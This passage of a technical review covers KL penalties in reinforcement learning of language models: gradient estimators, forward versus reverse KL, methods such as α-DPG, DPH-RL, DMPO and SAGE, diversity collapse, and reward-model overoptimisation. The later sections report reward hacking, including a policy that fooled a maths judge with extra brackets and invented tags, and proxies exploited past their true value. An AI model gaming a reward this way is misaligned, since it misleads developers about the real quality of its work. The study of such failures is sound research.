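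These errors matter more when the policy has to move further. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on maths problems with β = 0.001. K3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient produced similar curves of reward against KL, probably because the policy stayed close to the reference. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the policy started much further from the reference. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, but K3 in the loss made little progress.

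Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared K1 and K3 in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with β between 0.05 and 1. K1 in the loss made some runs unstable, and K3 in the reward made accuracy collapse partly or completely at every β. Both results fit the coin example. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss trained stably.

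Using K1 in the reward produced better models than using K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, their accuracy was higher.

| Model | Maths | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

For Qwen, adding K3 to both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, also beat K3 in the loss alone. But at the same β, K3 in the loss can apply a stronger penalty, as it does in the coin example, and accuracy fell as β rose in these experiments. Some of K1's advantage may therefore come from a weaker effective penalty.

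The diversity results, however, favour K3 in the loss. When Shah and colleagues tracked Qwen during training, it gave higher entropy and a lower forward KL from the reference than K1 in the reward. They add that these measurements don't explain the difference in accuracy. Correcting the gradient may therefore improve accuracy without making the policy broader.

### References with very low variance

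An overconfident reference can destabilise training even if the gradient is correct. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose reference policy draws actions from a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². If the policy takes action a, the gradient of the penalty contains the term (a − μ₀)/σ₀². For an action 0.1 from the mean, this term is 10 when the variance is 0.01 and 100 when it is 0.001, so the penalty can outweigh the reward.

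Neural networks trained to imitate expert demonstrations are prone to this problem. Rudner and colleagues found that the networks' variance shrank towards zero in situations unlike the demonstrations, where the networks should be least certain. To isolate the effect of low variance, the researchers fixed a reference's average actions, which achieved 60% of the best performance, and changed only its variance. As the variance fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the KL divergence and the gradients exploded, and the policy learned poorly or stopped learning.

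The neural-network references in these experiments had a minimum variance of about 0.01, but the penalty still pulled the policy towards bad actions in unfamiliar situations. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows away from its data, worked much better. On a door-opening task where the references had the same average actions, the policy succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the Gaussian process's variance and at most 20% with variances from neural networks.

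Language models probably face a milder version of this problem, because their penalty grows only with the logarithm of the reference's confidence. If the reference gives a token a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the log-ratio rises by 6.9. This adds 0.69 to the penalty at β = 0.1, enough to cancel most of a checker's reward of 1, but only 0.007 at β = 0.001.

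## Does matching with another divergence keep more diversity?

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL from the policy to the target. A developer could keep the same target and minimise a different divergence. Kruszewski and colleagues recommend this for RLVR. They regard the filtered model as a sound target and blame the reverse KL for the diversity that policies lose when trained towards it.

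### When the two directions disagree

Both KL divergences are zero only when the policy equals the target, so if the model can represent the target and training finds the minimum, either one gives the same policy. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) give two reasons the choice can still matter in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. When the model can't represent the target, each divergence can have a different best policy. Even when it can, one divergence may be easier for gradient descent to minimise than another.

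The two policies from the discussion of small β illustrate the case of a restricted model. In the checker example, the broad policy keeps B, C and D in the reference's ratios, while the narrow one produces only B and occasionally A. With β = 0.05, their divergences are as follows.

| Policy | Success rate | Reverse KL to the target | Forward KL from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90% | 1.67 | 0.11 |
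| Narrow | 99% | 0.65 | infinite |

The narrow policy never produces C or D, so they add nothing to its reverse KL. Producing B more often than the target does adds only 0.50 nats. The broad policy's wrong answers add 1.77 nats to its reverse KL because the target gives them almost no probability.

A tenth of the target's samples are D, which the narrow policy never produces, so the policy's forward KL is infinite. If the policy instead gave C and D a probability of 0.0001 each, its forward KL would be about 2.8.

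### Why the reverse KL to the filtered model is infinite

The reverse KL can't be used when the target is the filtered model. The filtered model gives A a probability of zero, so the sum contains the term π(A) log(π(A)/0), which is infinite for any policy that could produce A. A softmax gives every output some probability, so every language model is infinitely far from the filtered model by this measure, however often it errs. RLVR avoids the problem by using a positive β, which leaves wrong answers a tiny probability in the target.

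The forward KL stays finite because the filtered model never produces A, so A drops out of the average. If p is the filtered model, μ the policy's success rate and q its distribution among correct answers only, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)=\log\frac{1}{\mu}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term measures errors, and the second measures how far the mix of correct answers has moved from the reference's. Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization uses the same two terms. With λ = 1, its objective equals the negative forward KL from an even split over the correct answers.

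The formula also shows a drawback of the forward KL, that it penalises errors lightly. A policy that is wrong 10% of the time but otherwise perfect has a forward KL of 0.105. A policy that is always right but cuts D's share from 10% to 1%, in favour of B, has a forward KL of 0.146. Between these two policies, minimising the forward KL would favour the first, which keeps D but makes errors.

### Turning a divergence into a reward

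Distributional policy gradient (DPG), the algorithm behind the distributional control described earlier, minimises the forward KL with samples from the policy. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{\pi(x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(x)\right].$$

This is an ordinary policy gradient with p/π as the reward, so an output gets a higher reward when the policy produces it less often than the target does.

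Go and colleagues extend the rule to the whole family of f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, they define

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,p)=\sum_x p(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}\right)$$

and prove that its gradient is

$$\nabla D_f(\pi\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\!\left[f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)}\right)\nabla\log\pi(x)\right].$$

The reward is therefore −f′(π/p). Choosing f(t) = −log t gives the forward KL, with reward p/π. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the reverse KL, with reward log(p/π) minus a constant, which is minus infinity for outputs with zero probability under the target. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, has reward log(1 + p/π) minus a constant. It stays finite for those outputs and grows slowly as π becomes small relative to p.

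Kruszewski and colleagues use α-divergences, a family that runs from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL as α approaches 1. Their method, α-DPG, gives each output the reward

$$\min\!\left(\left(\frac{p(x)}{\pi(x)}\right)^{1-\alpha}-1,\;M\right),$$

where M is a cap. The table applies this to the policy that three exact steps of reward maximisation produced in the checker example. It leaves out the −1, which doesn't affect the average gradient.

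| Output | Policy | Filtered model | Checker's reward | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.132 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.619 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.198 | 0.30 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.052 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.00 |

At α = 0, D's reward is twice B's because training has made D too rare. At α = 0.999, the rewards are almost the same as the checker's, so α-DPG becomes plain reward maximisation. Kruszewski and colleagues prove more generally that, close to α = 1, the divergence from the filtered model depends almost entirely on the success rate. At α = 0.999, one percentage point of accuracy outweighs about ten units of divergence among the correct answers.

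Their small example has three outputs, of which the first and third are correct, and a target that splits its probability evenly between those two. A policy that spreads its probability almost evenly over all three is wrong 34% of the time, while one with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 is wrong 10% of the time. At α = 0, the almost even policy has the lower divergence from the target (0.42 against 0.57), but at α = 0.5 the more accurate policy does (0.58 against 0.75).

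### A different path to the same target

The forward KL also changes how training proceeds. A reward of p/π cancels the factor π(x) that makes common outputs pull ahead under plain reward maximisation. When each output has its own logit, the logit of output x then rises at the rate

$$p(x)-\pi(x).$$

For the policy in the table, D's logit rises at 0.048 and B's falls at 0.019. Under the checker's reward, D's rises at 0.007 and B's at 0.082, so B's lead grows. In this simple setting, the forward KL is also a convex function of the logits, so exact gradient steps can't get stuck at a narrow policy. Changing the divergence could therefore preserve diversity even in a model that can represent the target.

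Sampling removes part of this advantage. D gets no direct reward until training samples it, and if D has become very rare by then, the reward is enormous. Kruszewski and colleagues found training unstable for α of about 0.5 or less without a cap on the reward, so they capped it at M = 10. At α = 0, the cap takes effect once the policy makes an output more than 11 times rarer than the target does. Beyond that point the correction is too weak, and the method no longer minimises the exact forward KL.

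The method also needs the reference's success rate on each problem to compute p. Kruszewski and colleagues estimated this rate from the four answers already sampled during training. Using 128 reference samples brought no clear improvement.

A simpler way to minimise the forward KL is to sample answers from the reference, discard the wrong ones and fine-tune on the rest. This needs no reward or cap, but the model can overfit to a fixed pool of answers, and the pool contains few answers to hard problems. α-DPG samples from the policy, which produces more correct answers as it improves.

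Go and colleagues compared four divergences on thirteen tasks, including avoiding social bias and writing code that compiles. None was best on every task, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence often gave a good balance between alignment and diversity. On many targets, minimising it led to a lower forward KL than minimising the forward KL directly. A perfect optimiser would have reached the lowest possible forward KL by minimising it directly, so how easily training can minimise a divergence matters as well as where its minimum lies.

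### The theorem-proving experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on proofs in Lean, using DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model. They held out 200 of 10,000 solvable problems for testing and trained on the rest for 200 steps, with four attempts at each of 128 problems per step. They sampled 256 proofs for each test problem. Their main GRPO baseline had no KL penalty, and another had a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, far higher than is usual in RLVR.

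The last column measures the variety of lemmas, the previously proved statements that a proof can use.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 | Lemma entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
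| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 2.85 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

GRPO without a penalty showed the usual pattern of improving single attempts, by almost 15 percentage points, but falling behind the original model when each had 16 attempts. On one closely examined problem, GRPO wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. In α-DPG, low values of α gave the best coverage and high values gave the best single-attempt accuracy.

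The difference in coverage comes mostly from problems that the policies lost. With α = 0.25, the policy solved seven problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, and failed three that the original model had solved. With α = 0.999, the policy gained six and lost 16. GRPO with β = 0.1 gained four and lost three. Chance accounts for some of these changes, since a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% probability of failing every attempt in a set of 256.

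The GRPO run with β = 0.1 is hard to reconcile with the claim that the reverse KL causes the loss of diversity. Its coverage was only 1.5 percentage points, or three test problems, below that of the best α-DPG run, and its proofs used a slightly wider variety of lemmas. This may be because GRPO normally puts the K3 estimator in the loss function, where its gradient is on average that of a forward-KL penalty. If this run did so too, it wasn't a pure reverse-KL baseline.

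Comparing methods at equal accuracy also shrinks the advantage of α-DPG. GRPO scored 70.0% on single attempts and covered 81.0% of the problems. Three α-DPG runs, with α at 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98, came within half a point of that accuracy and covered 86.0%, 81.5% and 83.5%. The advantage is therefore between half a point and five points, and such uneven results from neighbouring settings suggest a lot of noise. ReMax, another policy gradient method without a penalty, scored 69.5% on single attempts and covered 84.5%, which is within the range of those three runs. A GRPO variant that gives extra credit to unlikely correct proofs did about as well as α = 0.9, with 67.7% accuracy and 86.0% coverage. So α mainly gives developers a convenient way to balance accuracy against coverage, and other methods can achieve nearly the same results.

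Every policy in the table is also far from the filtered model, which by definition is always correct. Part of that gap is due to the test problems being new to the policy. But the runs with low α improved accuracy much less than GRPO did, so they may have kept more variety partly because they changed less in training.

Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from one task and one base model. They also note that failing a checker more often does little harm in theorem proving, where Lean rejects bad proofs, but could matter if developers used the method to enforce rules of behaviour.

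### A forward-KL penalty is a different objective

Other methods keep the reward and replace only the penalty, so that the policy maximises

$$\sum_x\pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi).$$

This doesn't match the usual target in forward KL, because it has an optimum of its own. At that optimum, moving a little probability between outputs can't help, so r(x) + βπ₀(x)/π(x) must equal the same constant Λ for every output. Solving for the policy gives

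$$\pi(x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(x)}{\Lambda-r(x)}.$$

Tang and Munos found the same formula for K3 in the loss. The table compares the two penalties on the four-output example, using its original rewards.

| Penalty | β | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Effective outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 3.0 |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 2.6 |
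| Reverse KL | 0.01 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Forward KL | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.965 | 0.99 | 1.2 |

At β = 0.1, both penalties give the same average reward, but the forward-KL penalty gives a narrower policy that also produces the worthless output 5% of the time. At β = 0.01, the forward-KL penalty keeps more of B and C than the reverse-KL penalty does. As β falls, a lower-scoring output's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β under the forward-KL penalty, but exponentially under the reverse-KL penalty. The forward-KL penalty therefore keeps outputs from vanishing, but one output can still take most of the probability.

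A checker gives every correct answer the same reward r, so Λ − r is also the same for each, and correct answers keep their relative probabilities from the reference model under either penalty. The two optima differ only in the total probability of wrong answers. If switching to a forward-KL penalty makes correct answers more varied in RLVR, the reason must be that training proceeds differently or that the model can't represent the optimum.

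### Rehearsing what the model already knows

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, combine a forward-KL term with reward training in a method called DPH-RL. They first draw eight answers to each training problem from the original model. In the Llama experiments, problems with at least six correct answers go into a rehearsal set. On the remaining problems, the policy maximises reward with no KL penalty.

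On the rehearsal set, the policy learns to reproduce the original model's correct answers and gets no reward. This lowers the forward KL from the original model. Training needs only the stored answers, so the original model doesn't have to stay in memory. A second version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and tested it on Bird, the benchmark it was trained for, and on Spider, a different set of databases. They also tested the same models on maths, and the last column shows pass@k averaged over six sets of problems, with k between 8 and 64.

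| Method | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, pass@16 | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

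On Bird, the reverse-KL penalty and the forward-KL version of DPH-RL perform almost equally, and both fall short of the original model's coverage at 16 attempts. DPH-RL does better on Spider and especially in maths, where the other trained models lost much of their ability. These results are therefore better evidence that rehearsal prevents forgetting than that it preserves different answers to the same question.

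The comparison also changes both the divergence and the data. The forward-KL term uses correct answers from the original model, while a reverse-KL penalty has to use the policy's own samples. Training on fresh examples of old skills could help regardless of which divergence is used.

When Li and colleagues applied both rehearsal and reward training to every problem, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the original model's level, but single-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's. Rehearsing only the problems that the model already solves reliably gives better accuracy, but does not protect the variety of answers to harder problems.

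In separate experiments, training on maths raised the average pass@k of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 65.4% to 67.7% with GRPO, 68.0% with a reverse-KL penalty and 70.4% with the forward-KL version of DPH-RL. It lowered Llama's average from 55.1% to 51.8% with GRPO, 49.6% with the reverse-KL penalty and 54.4% with forward-KL DPH-RL.

### Matching within a group of samples

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents another method, DMPO, as an approximation to forward-KL matching. For each group of eight sampled answers, DMPO builds a target distribution over the group in which each answer's share is proportional to exp(reward/temperature). It then compares these shares with the policy's relative preferences within the group and adds the average squared difference to the GRPO loss. The target doesn't involve a reference model.

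They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on optimisation problems such as finding a short route through a set of cities. These problems have many valid solutions of different quality, so the reward depends on how close a solution comes in quality to one from a standard algorithm. On problems presented as images, average quality was 43.1% with DMPO and 38.4% with GRPO. On problems presented as text, it was 43.9% with DMPO and 40.1% with GRPO. A separately trained model averaged 44.5% with DMPO and 42.5% with GRPO on six sets of maths problems.

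The gains in quality are solid, but it isn't clear that they come from diversity. Using the matching term without the GRPO loss gave 38.5% on the image problems, about the same as GRPO. DMPO also ended with lower entropy than GRPO, which Li and colleagues interpret as confident execution of different strategies. As evidence of variety, they report that quality with 16 samples was 58.3% for DMPO and 51.9% for GRPO, but better single answers could produce much of that gap.

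DMPO measures the policy's preferences by average log-probability per token so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage, but this further weakens its link to the forward KL. The two 100-token proofs discussed earlier have token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, so the first is about 130,000 times as likely as the second, yet their shares under DMPO's measure are 53% and 47%. If the two proofs earned equal reward, the loss would be almost as low as for a perfect match.

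For the same reason, a perfect match within every group wouldn't make the policy sample answers in proportion to exp(reward/temperature), although the paper claims it would. The temperature in the main experiments was 1/15, so an answer whose reward is 0.3 higher than another's gets 90 times its share of the group's target. The answers' averages per token rarely differ that much, so the loss keeps lowering the probability of answers with lower rewards, which may be why entropy fell.

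### The case for keeping the reverse KL

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, object to both removing the KL penalty and replacing it with the forward KL. They argue that the reverse KL stops the policy from overfitting to sparse rewards, and that the forward KL often puts probability on outputs that earn no reward and so improves single-attempt accuracy only a little.

The Lean results partly support them, since α = 0 raised pass@1 by 6.5 percentage points and GRPO raised it by 14.7. DPH-RL is a counterexample, because its forward-KL version beat GRPO on single attempts on both database benchmarks. It avoids the problem by rehearsing only correct answers to questions the model already handles well.

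Lee and colleagues keep the reverse KL but multiply the reference by a guide function g(x), which they write as q. The target becomes

$$\pi^*(x)\propto g(x)\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

In the checker example, setting g to 6 for D and 1 for the other outputs would change the filtered model's split among B, C and D from 60:30:10 to 40:20:40. Changing the reference this way is equivalent to adding β log g(x) to the reward. SAGE is therefore closely related to mode-anchored reward augmentation, whose bonus also offsets a low reference probability.

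The paper proves that a large enough g can raise the probability of any rare correct output above a chosen level, provided the reference can produce that output. But nobody knows in advance which rare outputs are correct, so Lee and colleagues base g on signals such as how surprising a token is or how many continuations look plausible. They concede that surprise mostly reflects unusual wording, but report that SAGE improved both pass@1 and pass@256 with three training algorithms on a 7-billion-parameter maths model.

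### Target, divergence or both?

GX-Chen and colleagues blame diversity collapse on the target distribution, while Kruszewski and colleagues blame the divergence. Dymetman, a co-author of the Lean paper, attributes it to the combination of reverse KL, a small β and a model that can't represent the target.

GX-Chen and colleagues are right when rewards differ slightly and β is small, because the target is then narrow and a policy that matched it in forward KL would be just as narrow. Their explanation works less well for equal rewards, since the runs in their own 1-or-2 task ended far narrower than their target.

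If the GRPO run with β = 0.1 used the reverse KL, the reverse KL can't be the whole explanation either, because that run kept its coverage. Its target was still practically the filtered model on most problems, so the larger β must have helped by changing how training approached the target. This fits Dymetman's emphasis on small β. But Dymetman also found that a model able to represent the target collapsed at small β when training started from the reference, so collapse doesn't require misspecification.

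A few experiments could separate these explanations, and the easiest needs no training. On problems that the reference solves fairly often, researchers can sample the filtered model exactly by discarding the reference's wrong answers, then compare the variety of the remaining answers with that of a trained policy's correct answers. If the two are equally narrow, the target is the cause, but if the trained policy is narrower, the loss happened during training.

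Researchers could then fine-tune the same model on many of those filtered samples. If the result is both accurate and varied, the model can represent a broad solution. Further training from that point with the reverse KL at a small β would show whether the solution stays broad. If it does, ordinary training probably fails because of where it starts. If it narrows again, either the reverse KL favours a narrower policy that the model can represent, or sampling noise is causing the drift. Larger groups of samples would help to distinguish the two.

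It would also be useful to train models with reverse KL and forward KL to the same targets, at β = 0.1 and β = 0.001. Every run should stop at the same accuracy, so that slower training isn't mistaken for better preservation of diversity. If Dymetman's account is right, the difference in diversity between the two divergences should be much larger at β = 0.001. If only the choice of divergence mattered, the difference should be similar at both settings.

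Kruszewski and colleagues propose raising α gradually during a run, so that training first favours coverage and then accuracy. If the final policy kept more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, that would suggest the path of training matters. If both reached the same coverage, the lost variety would more likely be due to limits on which policies the model can represent. The run would have to continue at the high α until the policy stopped narrowing, because a policy measured earlier could seem to have kept variety that it was still losing.

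## Does staying close to the reference model protect against a faulty proxy?

Developers use the KL penalty both to keep outputs varied and to limit the harm when the reward is wrong. A policy can do well at one and badly at the other.

Suppose the reward model in the four-output example is right about A, B and C but wrong about D, which it scores 1.0 although D is worthless. This is still a good reward model by ordinary standards, since its scores correlate at 0.87 with the true values across samples from the reference. The table shows how the target changes as β falls.

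| β | KL to reference | Average reward | Average true value | Effective outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.75 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

As β decreases, the true value peaks at about 0.67 near β = 0.25 and then falls to zero, while the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this pattern overoptimisation. Between β = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the effective number of outputs stays at 3.0 but D's share grows from 20% to 34%, so the policy becomes noticeably worse without becoming less varied. A policy that always produces B has no variety, yet its true value of 0.80 is higher than any in the table.

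An entropy bonus does only the first job. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared RLHF with a KL penalty to RLHF with an entropy bonus and no reference. With the bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model overoptimised rapidly at all but the lowest learning rates, while well-tuned runs with the KL penalty stayed close to the reference. Two other sizes of Pythia drifted about as far from the reference with the bonus but did not collapse immediately, so a KL divergence that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

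### Proxy and gold reward models

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

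The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, two simple curves fitted the gain R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n sampling and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

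Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The gold score took much more KL to rise and then fall under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n sampling, so a given KL doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under different methods.

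Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL, but its gold score at that KL was no better. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. If it holds, the penalty protects against a faulty proxy only by limiting how far the policy moves, not by steering it towards outputs that the proxy scores correctly.

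Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise. If the gold score has four times the variance of the noise, 80% of any gain in the proxy score is a real improvement. Such noise shrinks the improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to outputs unlike the ones the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

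### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The curve for reinforcement learning also describes other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the fact that the gold score rises and then falls.

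Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data, which the 2022 curves didn't describe cleanly. In their model, the true rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL budget of K that learns from M comparisons then can't gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

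where p is the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. The part with K is the square-root formula for the frontier, now as a limit on true reward. The part with M implies that ten times as much data justifies only log 10, or 2.3, extra nats. Moving further can't bring more true reward, though the formula doesn't predict a fall.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the highest gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, but for the two larger proxies the square root fitted better when the labels had no noise. They selected or reweighted samples from the reference model and did not train policies, so their experiments can't show whether a penalty changes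 which policy training produces.

Recent results disagree on whether staying close to the reference model protects against a faulty proxy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored replies without reasoning first, using KL penalty weights (β) of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Every run showed similar reward hacking under the gold judge, which agrees with the 2022 finding. But even the strongest of these penalties was weak. With GRPO's normalised rewards and β = 0.1, each additional standard deviation of reward multiplies the ratio of a reply's probability under the target distribution to its probability under the reference model by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

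*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that the penalty clearly helped when the reward was easy to exploit. The table gives win rates against reference replies for chat, and accuracy on school arithmetic for maths.

| Task and reward | Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
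| Chat, learned reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Chat, learned reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths, language model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Maths, rule-based checker | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths, rule-based checker | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the maths judge with extra brackets and invented tags. With the rule-based checker, there was less to exploit and the penalty lowered accuracy. The chat results suggest that a penalty does more than imitate early stopping, because the runs without a penalty also stopped early. Part of the penalty's advantage may come from tuning, since only the runs with a penalty had a penalty strength to adjust.

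Gradient regularisation, the method in the last column, penalises the size of the policy gradient instead of the distance from the reference. This steers training away from narrow peaks, where a small change to the policy makes the reward drop sharply. The theory is that such peaks are often errors in the proxy, but the method could still favour an error that covers a broad region. The paper also tested periodic reference resets, like those of Huang and colleagues. On summarisation, these raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β did as well. Resets aim at the same target as a smaller β, so the path training takes must affect how much the policy exploits the proxy.

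### When a tiny KL allows a huge reward

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a small KL could guarantee a good outcome. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The answer depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare under the reference, which is described by the tail of the reward distribution. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that P(U > t)·e^{ct} grows without limit for every positive c.

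Suppose the reward under the reference has the heavy tail P(U > t) = 1/t² for t above 1, which gives it a mean of 2. A reward above 10,000 then has a chance of 10⁻⁸. A policy that raises this chance to 0.001, and otherwise behaves like the reference, adds about 20 to the mean, because rewards above 10,000 average 20,000. The KL is only

$$0.001\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-8}}+0.999\log\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-8}}\approx 0.01.$$

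When the threshold is one million, the reference model has a 10⁻¹² chance of producing a reward above it. Raising that chance to 0.00001 also adds about 20 to the average reward, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats. The average reward can therefore increase by any amount while the KL divergence goes to zero.

Lighter tails don't allow this. If the reward had the exponential tail e^{−t}, adding 20 to its mean would require a KL divergence of at least about 17 nats. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, it would require at least 200 nats.

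A heavy tail also makes the formula for the target undefined, because Z, the average of exp(r/β), is infinite for every β. The penalised objective then has no maximum, and no penalty weight is large enough to make it safe.

The first theorem proves the general version of this example, and a further theorem extends it to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text. Another shows that if the true value V is light-tailed, a policy whose KL goes to zero can't gain any true value over the reference. Together they imply that a policy can have a very high reward and almost no KL without any improvement in true value. None of the three requires the error to be independent of the true value.

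"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome, because the policy ends up about as good as the reference, not worse. If the true value lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its average to √(KL/2). A KL of 0.01 nats limits the loss to about 0.07, but at 2 nats the limit is 1, which is the whole range and so gives no protection. The guarantee also depends on how bad the worst outcomes are. In a reply under the forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a co-author explains that KL hardly restricts the average of anything heavy-tailed, so if the true value has rare, extreme losses, a tiny KL can't rule them out.

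### Light tails and independence

For light tails, Kwa and colleagues prove a more hopeful result. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value at the optimum grows without limit as β falls to zero. With normal distributions this is easy to see. If V has a variance of 4 and X a variance of 1, the target raises the average of V by 4/β and the average of X by 1/β, so most of the extra reward is real. (The theorem needs somewhat lighter tails than its statement requires. With the exponential tail e^{−t}, Z becomes infinite once β reaches 1, so there is no optimum below that.)

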